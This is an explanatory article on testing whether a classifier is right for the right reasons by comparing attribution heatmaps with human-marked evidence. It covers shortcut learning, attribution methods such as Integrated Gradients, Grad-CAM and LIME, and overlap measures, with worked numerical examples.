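# Comparing a model's explanations with human reasoning to test whether it is right for the right reasons

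## Right answers and right reasons

A machine-learning model can give the right answer for a reason unrelated to the question. In a hypothetical example from the 2022 MIT News article *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*, a model correctly predicts that a skin lesion is cancerous, but only because of an unrelated blip on the clinical photograph. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the article, describes a real melanoma model that classified lesions as benign because of artifacts that happened to appear only in the dataset's benign photographs. Such a model can score well as long as the pattern holds, then fail on the first patient whose photograph doesn't fit it.

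One way to test whether an image classifier is right for the right reasons is to compare its reasons with a person's. Software estimates which parts of a photograph the model's output depended on, a person marks the part that matters, and a formula measures how much the two overlap. How strongly a close match supports the conclusion that the model is right for the right reasons depends on how classifiers learn their rules and on what "right reason" means.

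### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "malignant" or "benign". In a neural network, the rule for turning pixels into a label consists of a very large number of adjustable numbers. Developers collect photographs with known labels, and a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match those labels. Because the procedure rewards only matches, the network can learn to rely on either an irregular border or a blip in the corner if both go with cancer in the collected photographs.

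Because a model may memorise its training photographs, developers split the collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This catches memorisation but not reliance on the blip, because a random split leaves the blip as closely tied to cancer in the test photographs as in the training ones. To tell a rule based on the lesion from one based on the blip, developers need photographs on which the two rules give different answers. A collection in which blip and cancer nearly always occur together contains hardly any such photographs, however it is split, and more data from the same source does not help much.

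*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy demonstration using pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated which rule the experimenters intended. A small standard network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same placement, but dropped to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

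The same thing happens with photographs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) inserted a small patch into some of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share of dogs with the patch grew, accuracy fell on dogs without the patch and on ships with it.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the data at hand but is irrelevant to the intended task, so it fails when conditions change. Conditions change, for example, when the next hospital uses a different camera or someone photographs a cow on a beach instead of on grass.

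The worry that a right answer may be reached for the wrong reasons is older than neural networks. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated and reported his findings in *Clever Hans*. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present knew it. In blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. He was responding to a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Ordinary demonstrations could not reveal this because the questioner usually knew the answer, so Pfungst had to test Hans without the cue. A century later, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*,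 proposed training neural networks with a penalty for relying on inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such failures, including the Clever Hans effect, under the term shortcut learning. In 2022, *Shared Interest* introduced scores for comparing a model's explanations with human markings, which can be used to sort a whole dataset.

### Attributions, markings and faithfulness

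An attribution gives each part of an input (a pixel, a region, a word) a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the model's output. A heatmap, often called a "saliency map" in the literature, is an attribution drawn over an image. One method calculates how much the output would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. Another, a widely used method called LIME, alters the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to the results. The two methods can produce different estimates.

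Human-marked evidence is the region or words that a person marked as the basis for the correct answer. It may be an outline around a lesion, a box around a dog, or the sentence about aroma in a beer review.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces humans and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so an attribution that looks sensible may not deserve belief. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model's answer is correct or the explanation is faithful.

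Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show that an explanation can help people even when it has nothing to do with what the model used. The system highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for the model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who work with this system make better decisions because nicer-looking highlights accompany better answers. In practice, Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

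They conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided correct answers, because both bring in what people think the model *should* do. A heatmap that highlights the lesion is plausible to a dermatologist, but its overlap with a human marking cannot show that it is faithful. That requires separate evidence, without which we cannot tell whether a low overlap score is due to the model or the attribution method.

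Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs. If we required perfect faithfulness, we could not use explanations to test a model's reasons at all. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and ask instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input. That seems the right standard. A heatmap too coarse to separate two neighbouring words may still be good enough to show that a model depends on the corner of a photograph.

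### Two readings of "right reason"

Ross and colleagues consider a model right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". This definition contains two requirements, so a right reason could mean either a feature that a human would use or one that bears on the answer, whether or not any human uses it.

The difference hardly matters for pictures of dogs, but it does in medicine, where the aim may be to do better than humans. In that case, as Geirhos and colleagues remark, a model that follows the human rule is not what anyone wanted. A dermatologist who tried Shared Interest saw some heatmaps spread beyond the lesion onto the surrounding skin, where cancerous cells can lie, and wondered whether the model had picked up subtle changes that doctors miss. Scoring such a model against an outline of the lesion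 would penalise it for what may be a discovery. The human standard can also be too lenient, because a model that shared a human bias would pass. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, so they too rely on context, though its absence impairs them much less than it impairs networks.

Anyone deploying a model should care about the features that bear on the answer, since those are likely to keep working when the camera changes. But that standard is harder to apply. Grass is real evidence for a cow in most places where people photograph cows, and it becomes a shortcut only if the model must also work on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", so someone has to specify the conditions under which the model must work before its reasons can be sorted into right and wrong. Experts' markings are a stand-in for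 that judgement, and they are popular mainly because they can be collected.

### From overlap to right reasons

The inference runs in four steps:

1. The attribution shows what the model used.
2. The human marking shows what is relevant to the answer.
3. The overlap measure compares the two fairly.
4. Therefore high overlap indicates that the model is right for the right reasons.

Each step can fail, and the conclusion can fail even when the three premises hold.

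A heatmap is meant to show what the model used by giving every pixel or word its own score. This assumes that the parts contribute independently, which is false for a phrase like "not good". *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that heatmaps may also change under small perturbations or fail sanity checks, such as one that scrambles the model's internal numbers to see whether the heatmap changes. There is also no agreed test of whether a heatmap is faithful to what the model used. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

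Attributions can still help find shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a search based on explanations, using audio datasets built with five false correlations, four of which the models learned as shortcuts. The search described three of the four clearly and produced no false alarms. It described the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound". This is a decent result, but the test was small and the researchers had made the cues themselves.

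Annotators usually mark the object that the label names, but a person may need to see less or more than that to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the face is enough to tell that an animal is a dog, while someone may need to see the rink or a player to recognise a round black object as a hockey puck. People also differ in their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of moral judgements by humans and language models, used three annotators for each item and kept the full distribution of principles they selected instead of reducing it to one correct rationale. A single box around one region of an image loses this variation. Some predictive patterns in images are also almost invisible to the human eye, so annotators can neither mark them nor rule them out.

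Many attribution methods give each pixel a continuous score, so researchers have to choose a cut-off before comparing the result with a marked region. Simple gradients tend to produce scattered specks, whereas Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network, produces connected patches. Boggust and colleagues found that connected patches often get higher overlap scores, and they advise against comparing scores across attribution methods. If two teams used different methods, a difference in their overlap scores may have nothing to do with the models.

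If the attribution is faithful, the human marking is sound and the comparison is fair, high overlap establishes where in the input the model found its cue, but not what the cue was. In the toy pictures of stars and moons, a heatmap squarely on the star would fit a network that uses either shape or position. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant because they rely on texture and largely ignore shape. Texture and shape occupy the same pixels, so no outline drawn around the animal could separate them.

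Ross and colleagues describe a worse case, taken from earlier work by Caruana and others. A model meant to prioritize pneumonia patients learned from hospital records that asthma was associated with lower risk. Asthma actually increases the risk, but the patients with asthma had received better care from the start. A physician marking the relevant entries in those records would presumably have marked asthma, and a faithful attribution would have pointed to it too. The two would have agreed completely on that entry, even though the model had the direction of asthma's effect wrong.

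## How the overlap is measured

To measure overlap, an analyst computes an attribution and applies a threshold to its scores to get S, the set of parts that count as important to the model. The analyst then compares S with G, the set of parts a person marked. A different choice at any step can change the verdict on the same model and photograph.

### Computing an attribution

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the model's score for a class changes as one pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. For very small changes to a given photograph, a deep network behaves almost like such a weighted sum, with the gradients as weights. For a colour photograph,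 Simonyan and colleagues take the largest gradient, ignoring its sign, among a pixel's red, green and blue values. The whole map needs only one backward pass through the network, which takes very little computation.

Measuring importance by gradients can miss inputs that affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no importance, even though the output would fall to 0 if the input were 0.

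Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of evidence, and for images it is usually a black picture. For pixel i the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. It averages ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. This always works out: summed over all pixels, the attributions equal F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

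Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms, one of which is that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, points out that the uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so Integrated Gradients still rests on assumptions. Principled methods can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a rival method from the economics of cost sharing splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

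Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a black pixel gets an attribution of zero against a black baseline, even if the model relies on it. Testing whether a model relies on black pen marks therefore requires a different baseline.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, avoids the scattered specks of single-pixel gradients by working with feature maps: coarse grids inside an image network, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the photograph. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) breaks the method into steps. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, usually in the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradients across the map to get one weight, αₖ. It then adds up the maps Aᵏ with those weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

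L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The heatmap keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. On VGG, a widely used image network, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across, so a small mark and the edge of a lesion beside it can fall in the same cell.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes altered copies by greying out random selections of them. It then fits a simple model, a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible. The fitting gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Each patch's coefficient in the sum is its attribution. For text,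 LIME uses words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot express some explanations. For example, no combination of visible and hidden patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The weighted sum may also fit badly, but the analyst can check how well it predicts the outputs for the altered copies.

Occlusion is the most direct method. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's score at each position, to find out whether the model identifies the object or uses its surroundings. A sharp drop in the score means that the hidden region mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM produces very similar maps with a tiny fraction of the computation. However, a photograph with a grey hole in it may be unlike anything in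 the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that scramble pixels.

These methods use different definitions of importance. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, Integrated Gradients measures the effect of the whole change from the baseline, and LIME and occlusion measure the effect of removing an entire patch. If a model depends heavily on a black line, occlusion could show a large effect while Integrated Gradients with a black baseline shows none, even though both calculations are correct.

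### From scores to a set

Researchers use very different rules to decide which parts score high enough to enter S. In the Shared Interest study, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels whose gradients were more than one standard deviation above the average. With LIME, they kept the five superpixels that contributed most to the prediction. For beer reviews, they added words in order of importance until the model could make its original prediction with 85% confidence from those words alone. To draw boxes around objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the regions of Grad-CAM maps above 15% of the highest value.

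Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, set the threshold as a multiple of the map's average score and chose the multiple separately for each method, using a held-out set of photographs. The best multiple was 5 for plain gradients and 1 for the forerunner of Grad-CAM. This is reasonable for finding objects, but it would be a bad way to test a model's reasons, because some of the measured agreement would come from tuning the threshold to match human boxes.

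A threshold that keeps a fixed number of pixels can also understate how much of a large object the model used. If S always contains the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels and the marked object fills half the picture, S can cover at most half of the object. Boggust and colleagues consider such thresholds acceptable when the marked regions are all of similar size, as in standardised medical images. Otherwise they prefer a threshold based on the scores or on the model's behaviour.

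### Comparing the two sets

Boggust and colleagues use three measures. Here |G| is the number of pixels in G, G∩S contains the pixels in both sets, and G∪S contains those in at least one.

- Intersection over union: IoU = |G∩S| / |G∪S|
- Ground truth coverage: GTC = |G∩S| / |G|, the share of the human-marked evidence that the attribution also picks out
- Saliency coverage: SC = |G∩S| / |S|, the share of the attribution that lies within the human-marked evidence

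All three run from 0 to 1. IoU is the strictest because it falls both when the attribution misses marked pixels and when it includes pixels outside the marking. It reaches 1 only when the two sets are identical.

Suppose a photograph has 100 pixels and a dermatologist marks 20 of them as the lesion. An analyst computes a heatmap and tries two thresholds:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
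|---|---|---|
| Pixels in G | 20 | 20 |
| Pixels in S | 25 | 10 |
| Pixels in both | 10 | 8 |
| IoU | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Ground truth coverage | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Saliency coverage | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Ground truth coverage expected by chance | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Saliency coverage expected by chance | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both columns use the same model, photograph, heatmap and marking. With the looser threshold, the analyst would report that most of what the model used lies outside the lesion, but with the stricter one, four-fifths of it lies inside.

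A stricter threshold that only removes pixels from S cannot raise ground truth coverage, but it can raise or lower IoU. IoU rises if the ratio of removed pixels inside the lesion to removed pixels outside it is smaller than the current IoU. Here that ratio is 2 to 13, or 0.15, and the current IoU is 0.29, so IoU rises. Boggust and colleagues found that stricter thresholds lowered IoU on their photographs of vehicles, and they advise comparing scores only within one thresholding technique.

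The last two rows of the table show how the coverages relate to chance. If S were a random selection of pixels, about 20% of it would fall on the lesion, because the lesion covers 20% of the photograph. A random S would also cover 25% of the lesion under the looser threshold and 10% under the stricter one. Both coverages are therefore twice the chance level in the left-hand column and four times in the right-hand column. So although ground truth coverage fell from 0.50 to 0.40 under the stricter threshold, it doubled relative to chance.

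A raw score means little unless it is compared with the score random pixels would get. A saliency coverage of 0.80 is strong evidence of agreement when the object covers a fifth of the picture, but no evidence when it covers four-fifths, because random pixels would score about the same. Random pixels can also be too weak a baseline, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In medical images, organs sit in nearly the same place each time, so a fair baseline has to account for the anatomy.

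### The pointing game

The pointing game, a measure for images, avoids the threshold. Zhang and colleagues take the highest point of the heatmap for an object present in the photograph, and count a hit if that point falls on or within 15 pixels of any marked instance of the object. Accuracy is hits / (hits + misses), averaged over object categories.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that always points at the centre of the photograph, whatever it shows. On the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection, this rule scored 69.5%. Plain gradients from a network called GoogLeNet scored 79.3%, only about ten points higher. The best method, a contrastive version of Zhang and colleagues' own, scored 85.1%. Photographs in the COCO collection are more cluttered, and there the centre rule scored 27.7% and the best method 53.8%.

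The pointing game checks a single point, which can land on a dog whether the model used the whole animal or one ear. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the game measures only precision, so they changed the protocol to test recall as well. The method that scored highest in the pointing game was also the second worst of seven at drawing a box around the main object, with an error rate of 57.0% against 41.6% for plain gradients. It usually highlights only an object's most distinctive part, which is enough for pointing but not for boxing in the whole object. A better overlap score may therefore just mean that the measure suits the shape of a method's heatmaps.

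The pointing game was meant to test how well heatmaps locate objects, and it ignores whether the model classified the photograph correctly. In one failure described by Zhang and colleagues, the heatmap for "sink" peaks on the faucet, because faucets and sinks usually appear together. This miss is useful to someone looking for shortcuts. If the attribution is faithful, the model is relying on the faucet to recognize the sink, and a better heatmap would also peak there.

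Sundararajan and colleagues considered scoring attributions by the share that falls inside a human-drawn box. One reason they rejected the idea was that, in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as the insect, and the leaf may have contributed to the prediction. They write that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors of the model, errors of the attribution method and side effects of altering the input, so they turned to axioms instead.

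### Measures for text

For text, the sets contain words, or more precisely tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits a text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. The material includes film reviews, reports of clinical trials and claims to check against Wikipedia. Their token-level precision is the same quantity as saliency coverage, and recall is the same as ground truth coverage. Token F1 combines the two:

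F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the 100-pixel photograph, F1 would be 0.44 under the looser threshold and 0.53 under the stricter one. For a single item, F1 always moves in the same direction as IoU. ERASER also uses IOU F1, which counts a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage exceeds 0.5. For continuous scores, AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers every threshold and so removes the arbitrary cut-off. It is higher when a method ranks marked words above unmarked ones.

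People do not agree perfectly with each other, which limits how high a model can be expected to score. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average token F1 was 0.87 for the fact-checking claims but 0.62 for a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. On those questions, a model that scored 0.62 would agree with the majority as well as a typical person does. In some of the datasets, annotators also marked only enough evidence to justify the answer, so a model loses precision if it relies on a valid sentence that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive markings for some of the test documents.

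All the measures so far, for images and text alike, compare an explanation with a human's marking. In the terms of the previous section they concern plausibility. ERASER adds two measures of faithfulness that make no use of the marking when they score an explanation. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights:

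- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on ought to make it less confident. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone ought to produce nearly the same output. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good results for the explanation.

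DeYoung and colleagues applied these formulas to continuous scores by highlighting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaging the results. They scored the words using simple gradients, LIME, and attention (weights inside the network that set how much each word's representation contributes to the next stage), and also included random scores. The table gives their results for film reviews and short commonsense questions.

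| Scores from | Film reviews: agreement with humans (AUPRC) | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Commonsense questions: agreement with humans (AUPRC) | Commonsense questions: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 |

On both datasets, ranking the three methods by agreement with humans reverses their ranking by comprehensiveness. Since all three explain the same model, an analyst who picked the method with the highest overlap would have picked the one that scored worst on comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness. On two other datasets, LIME came first on both measures. But attention had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven datasets and the highest agreement with humans on five.

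Random scores reach 0.594 on the commonsense questions because people marked a large share of the words in those very short texts. Attention, at 0.606, is barely above random, and LIME is below it.

DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensiveness has limits. Deleting words leaves broken text that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a review makes the same point twice, deleting one mention may change nothing even though the model used both. Comprehensiveness may also favor LIME, since LIME works by deleting words and comprehensiveness gives high scores to words whose deletion affects the model's output.

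Some models are designed to make clear which words a prediction depends on. One part selects a passage, and a separate part predicts the answer from that passage alone. Even then, a model can predict accurately with low overlap. One such model reached an F1 score of 0.914 at classifying film reviews, but its selected words matched the human markings with a token F1 of only 0.285.

### Eight patterns of agreement and error

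Overlap is more informative when the analyst also checks whether the model's answer was right. Boggust and colleagues sorted photographs and beer reviews by their three measures and settled on eight recurring situations. The examples in the table come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and use LIME as the attribution method.

| Overlap | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is wrong |
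|---|---|---|
| High IoU | **Human aligned:** uses nearly the whole trailer truck | **Confuser:** uses the labelled moped but answers "motor scooter" |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | **Sufficient subset:** uses only the tractor's tire | **Insufficient subset:** uses the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart and answers "whippet" instead of "shopping cart" |
| Low IoU | **Sufficient context:** uses the rider's helmet to answer "snowmobile" | **Distractor:** uses the church behind a moped and answers "church" |
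| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | **Context dependent:** uses the streetcar and the tracks | **Context confusion:** uses a trailer truck and the field beside it and answers "harvester" |

The "sufficient context" category is the first place to look for right answers with wrong reasons. A model that recognizes snowmobiles by their helmeted riders, for example, might fail when there is no rider. "Context dependent" cases are harder to judge, because tracks are reasonable evidence of a streetcar in most places. "Sufficient subset" could mean that the model relies on too little, or that the person marked more of the image than necessary.

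The categories overlap more than the table shows. IoU cannot exceed either of the two coverages, so every image with low ground truth coverage also has low IoU. Taken literally, the definitions also place the tractor tire under "sufficient context". Analysts have to choose the cut-offs for high and low from the distribution of scores, and these cut-offs depend on the attribution method and the threshold.

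The same measures can also be used without existing markings. In Boggust and colleagues' probing tool, a user brushes over part of a photograph. The software then computes an attribution for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and lists the classes whose attributions best match the brushed region. In a photograph of an otterhound with a person, brushing over the dog's snout returned dog breeds. Brushing over the person's hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", none of which were in the picture. Hands often appear in photographs of these objects, so the result suggests a possible shortcut to investigate.

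### A dermatologist and a researcher try the method

Boggust and colleagues tried Shared Interest with two experts. The first, a dermatologist, spent 30 minutes with a melanoma classifier that the team had trained on lesion photographs from the 2016 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malignant and on benign lesions, was 0.822. The dataset's lesion outlines served as G, and the five most important superpixels from LIME served as S.

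After seeing malignant lesions in the "human aligned" group, the dermatologist remarked that "obviously it does a pretty good job". The "sufficient subset" group caused some concern because the model had ignored parts of lesions that contained meaningful signs of cancer. In the "sufficient context" and "distractor" groups, the model relied on skin at the edge of the picture or on the artifacts that appeared only in benign photographs. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few such cases, but there were many, and said "I would discard the model."

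The dermatologist changed course because of how often the problem occurred, which a handful of heatmaps could not have shown. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone browsing images at random might have missed it. That is plausible but untested, since no second dermatologist examined the same model without the tool. The session also did not show that the artifacts caused the benign predictions. Testing that would require removing the artifacts and running the model again.

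The second expert was a machine-learning researcher who had helped create Sufficient Input Subsets, a method that looks for a small set of words that is enough for a model to reach its prediction. In a 45-minute session, the researcher used Shared Interest to re-examine beer reviews from the original evaluation of Sufficient Input Subsets, with models that predict how a reviewer rated a beer's appearance. The original team had "skimmed through a big file" of unsorted reviews. With the reviews sorted by pattern, the researcher quickly noticed predictions based on the single word "beautiful", which could describe a beer's taste as easily as its appearance.

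In some reviews in the "sufficient context" group, the highlighted words lay entirely outside the human-marked evidence because the annotators had marked the wrong words or missed some. The researcher had never noticed a faulty annotation in the earlier work. A low overlap score may therefore be due to annotator error.

The researcher also concluded that the attribution method seemed to be capturing something meaningful, because most of the highlighted words fell within the human-marked evidence. This conclusion is shakier because it assumes the model had learned to use the right words, which is what the comparison is meant to test. An attribution method biased towards sensible-looking words would produce the same overlap, whatever words the model used.

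Each session had only one participant, so the studies show that the method can be useful to an expert, but not how often it would be. Boggust and colleagues treat the fidelity of attributions as a separate question, and acknowledge that Shared Interest inherits the errors of whatever attribution method it uses. Experiments that change the input have found attributions that miss the evidence the model actually used. The method also requires markings, which research datasets sometimes include but data from hospitals and companies rarely do, because they take so much time to produce.

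### Comparing concepts instead of regions

A region shows where the model found its evidence but not how it organises what it has learned. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) compares how models and people organise knowledge, without using heatmaps. It assumes that a model tends to confuse things it treats as similar, so a model that has learned something like human categories should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles.

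The human side of the comparison is a hierarchy of concepts that already exists, such as a medical classification of diseases. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the hierarchy groups the classes under broader headings such as "trees" and "fish". The software takes the probability that the model gives to each class and adds up the probabilities under each heading. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, at both levels. The main score, abstraction match, is the average drop in entropy from the specific level to the general one:

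M = average over images of [H(specific level) − H(general level)]

If a model splits its probability for a photograph 60/20/20 among three species of tree, the entropy at the class level is 1.37 bits. At the level of headings, all the probability falls under "trees" and the entropy is zero, so the match is 1.37. The model's only uncertainty is about the species of tree. If the same split falls on classes under three unrelated headings, the entropy does not drop and the match is zero. Boggust and colleagues found a photograph for which the model spread its probability over unrelated classes such as elephants and mushrooms, perhaps because both are grey. Its top answer was correct, but they suggest that a developer might want to penalise the model anyway.

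Two further measures identify particular confusions. Concept co-confusion finds pairs of concepts that the model often splits its probability between. Subgraph preference counts how often the model favours one part of the hierarchy over another, such as specific job titles over general ones.

Most of the CIFAR-100 classifier's mistakes did not fit the human hierarchy. The classifier seemed to group images by visual properties such as colour, whereas the hierarchy groups things by biology and use. This mismatch is not clearly a fault in the model. For one photograph, its prediction was divided among shark, whale and dolphin, which the hierarchy separates into fish and aquatic mammals. "Large ocean animal" is a sensible category for a tiny, blurry picture in which gills are hard to see.

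Boggust and colleagues also interviewed seven experts, three who work on language models and four who work with medical codes. The medical experts examined labels rather than a model, using MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. They found that the people who coded diseases in the records had not always followed the World Health Organization's standards, so a model trained on those labels could learn categories that are not in the official hierarchy. They also identified known problems in the hierarchy itself, some of which the organization has since addressed.

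This approach uses the model's outputs, so it does not depend on whether an attribution is faithful. However, it works only when the model is uncertain. If a melanoma classifier relies on an artifact and returns "benign" with near-total confidence, there is no confusion to analyse, and two classes hardly form a hierarchy to compare it with.

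## What agreement and disagreement can prove

Suppose an analyst has chosen an attribution method, a threshold and a measure of overlap, and finds that a melanoma classifier labels a photograph correctly but its explanation overlaps little with the human one. The model may have used a shortcut, but low overlap can also have several other causes, and high overlap is ambiguous too.

### Causes of low and high overlap

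| Overlap | Possible cause | Example with a lesion photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model uses a shortcut | It relies on a pen mark beside the lesion |
| Low | The attribution is wrong | The model uses the lesion, but the heatmap highlights a corner of the picture |
| Low | The marking is incomplete | The annotator left out a pale part of the lesion that the model uses |
| Low | The model uses valid evidence that nobody marked | It relies on faint changes in the surrounding skin |
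| High | The model is right for the right reasons | It relies on the lesion's irregular border |
| High | The attribution highlights objects whatever the model does | The model uses the pen mark, but the heatmap covers the lesion |
| High | The shortcut lies inside the marked region | The model uses a glare spot that one clinic's camera leaves on lesions |

Only the first of the four causes of low overlap is a fault in the model. An annotator who sees the heatmap can usually correct an incomplete marking. Valid evidence that the annotator did not mark is harder to recognise. The dermatologist who thought a model might detect changes beyond the lesion's edge could not tell whether it was doing this or relying on a shortcut.

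*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to isolate wrong attributions. The researchers asked six vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. Experts had already drawn boxes around the findings. The researchers kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when software painted the finding out of the box, and gave the same answer when software altered everything outside the box. In those cases, the model's answer depended on something in the box.

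None of the 11 existing attribution methods located it reliably. On VinDr-CXR, one of the three X-ray collections, occlusion had the highest average IoU, at 0.14, and only 22% of what it highlighted lay inside the experts' boxes. An analyst who saw these scores without the edited images could easily have concluded that the models used shortcuts. The comparison itself may explain some of the low scores, because Xiong and colleagues converted every heatmap into boxes, and a box around scattered pixels includes a lot of irrelevant image.

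In the same experiment, gradient-weighted attention, which combines a model's attention weights with gradients, covered 99.9% to 100% of the experts' boxes in all three collections. But only 8% to 39% of the area it highlighted was inside those boxes. Its near-perfect ground truth coverage mostly reflects how much of each image it highlighted, so coverage alone would have made the method look better than it was.

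Attributions can also point to a shortcut that the model does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using cues they had planted.

### How far a score should change the analyst's mind

An analyst can rarely rule out all but one cause of an overlap score, so it makes sense to treat the score as evidence that shifts a probability. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 30 of every 100 comparable models use a shortcut, and low overlap occurs in 70% of the models that use one and 30% of those that do not.

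| | Low overlap | High overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a shortcut | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Does not | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Of the 42 models with low overlap, 21 use a shortcut. By Bayes' rule:

P(shortcut | low overlap) = (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.50

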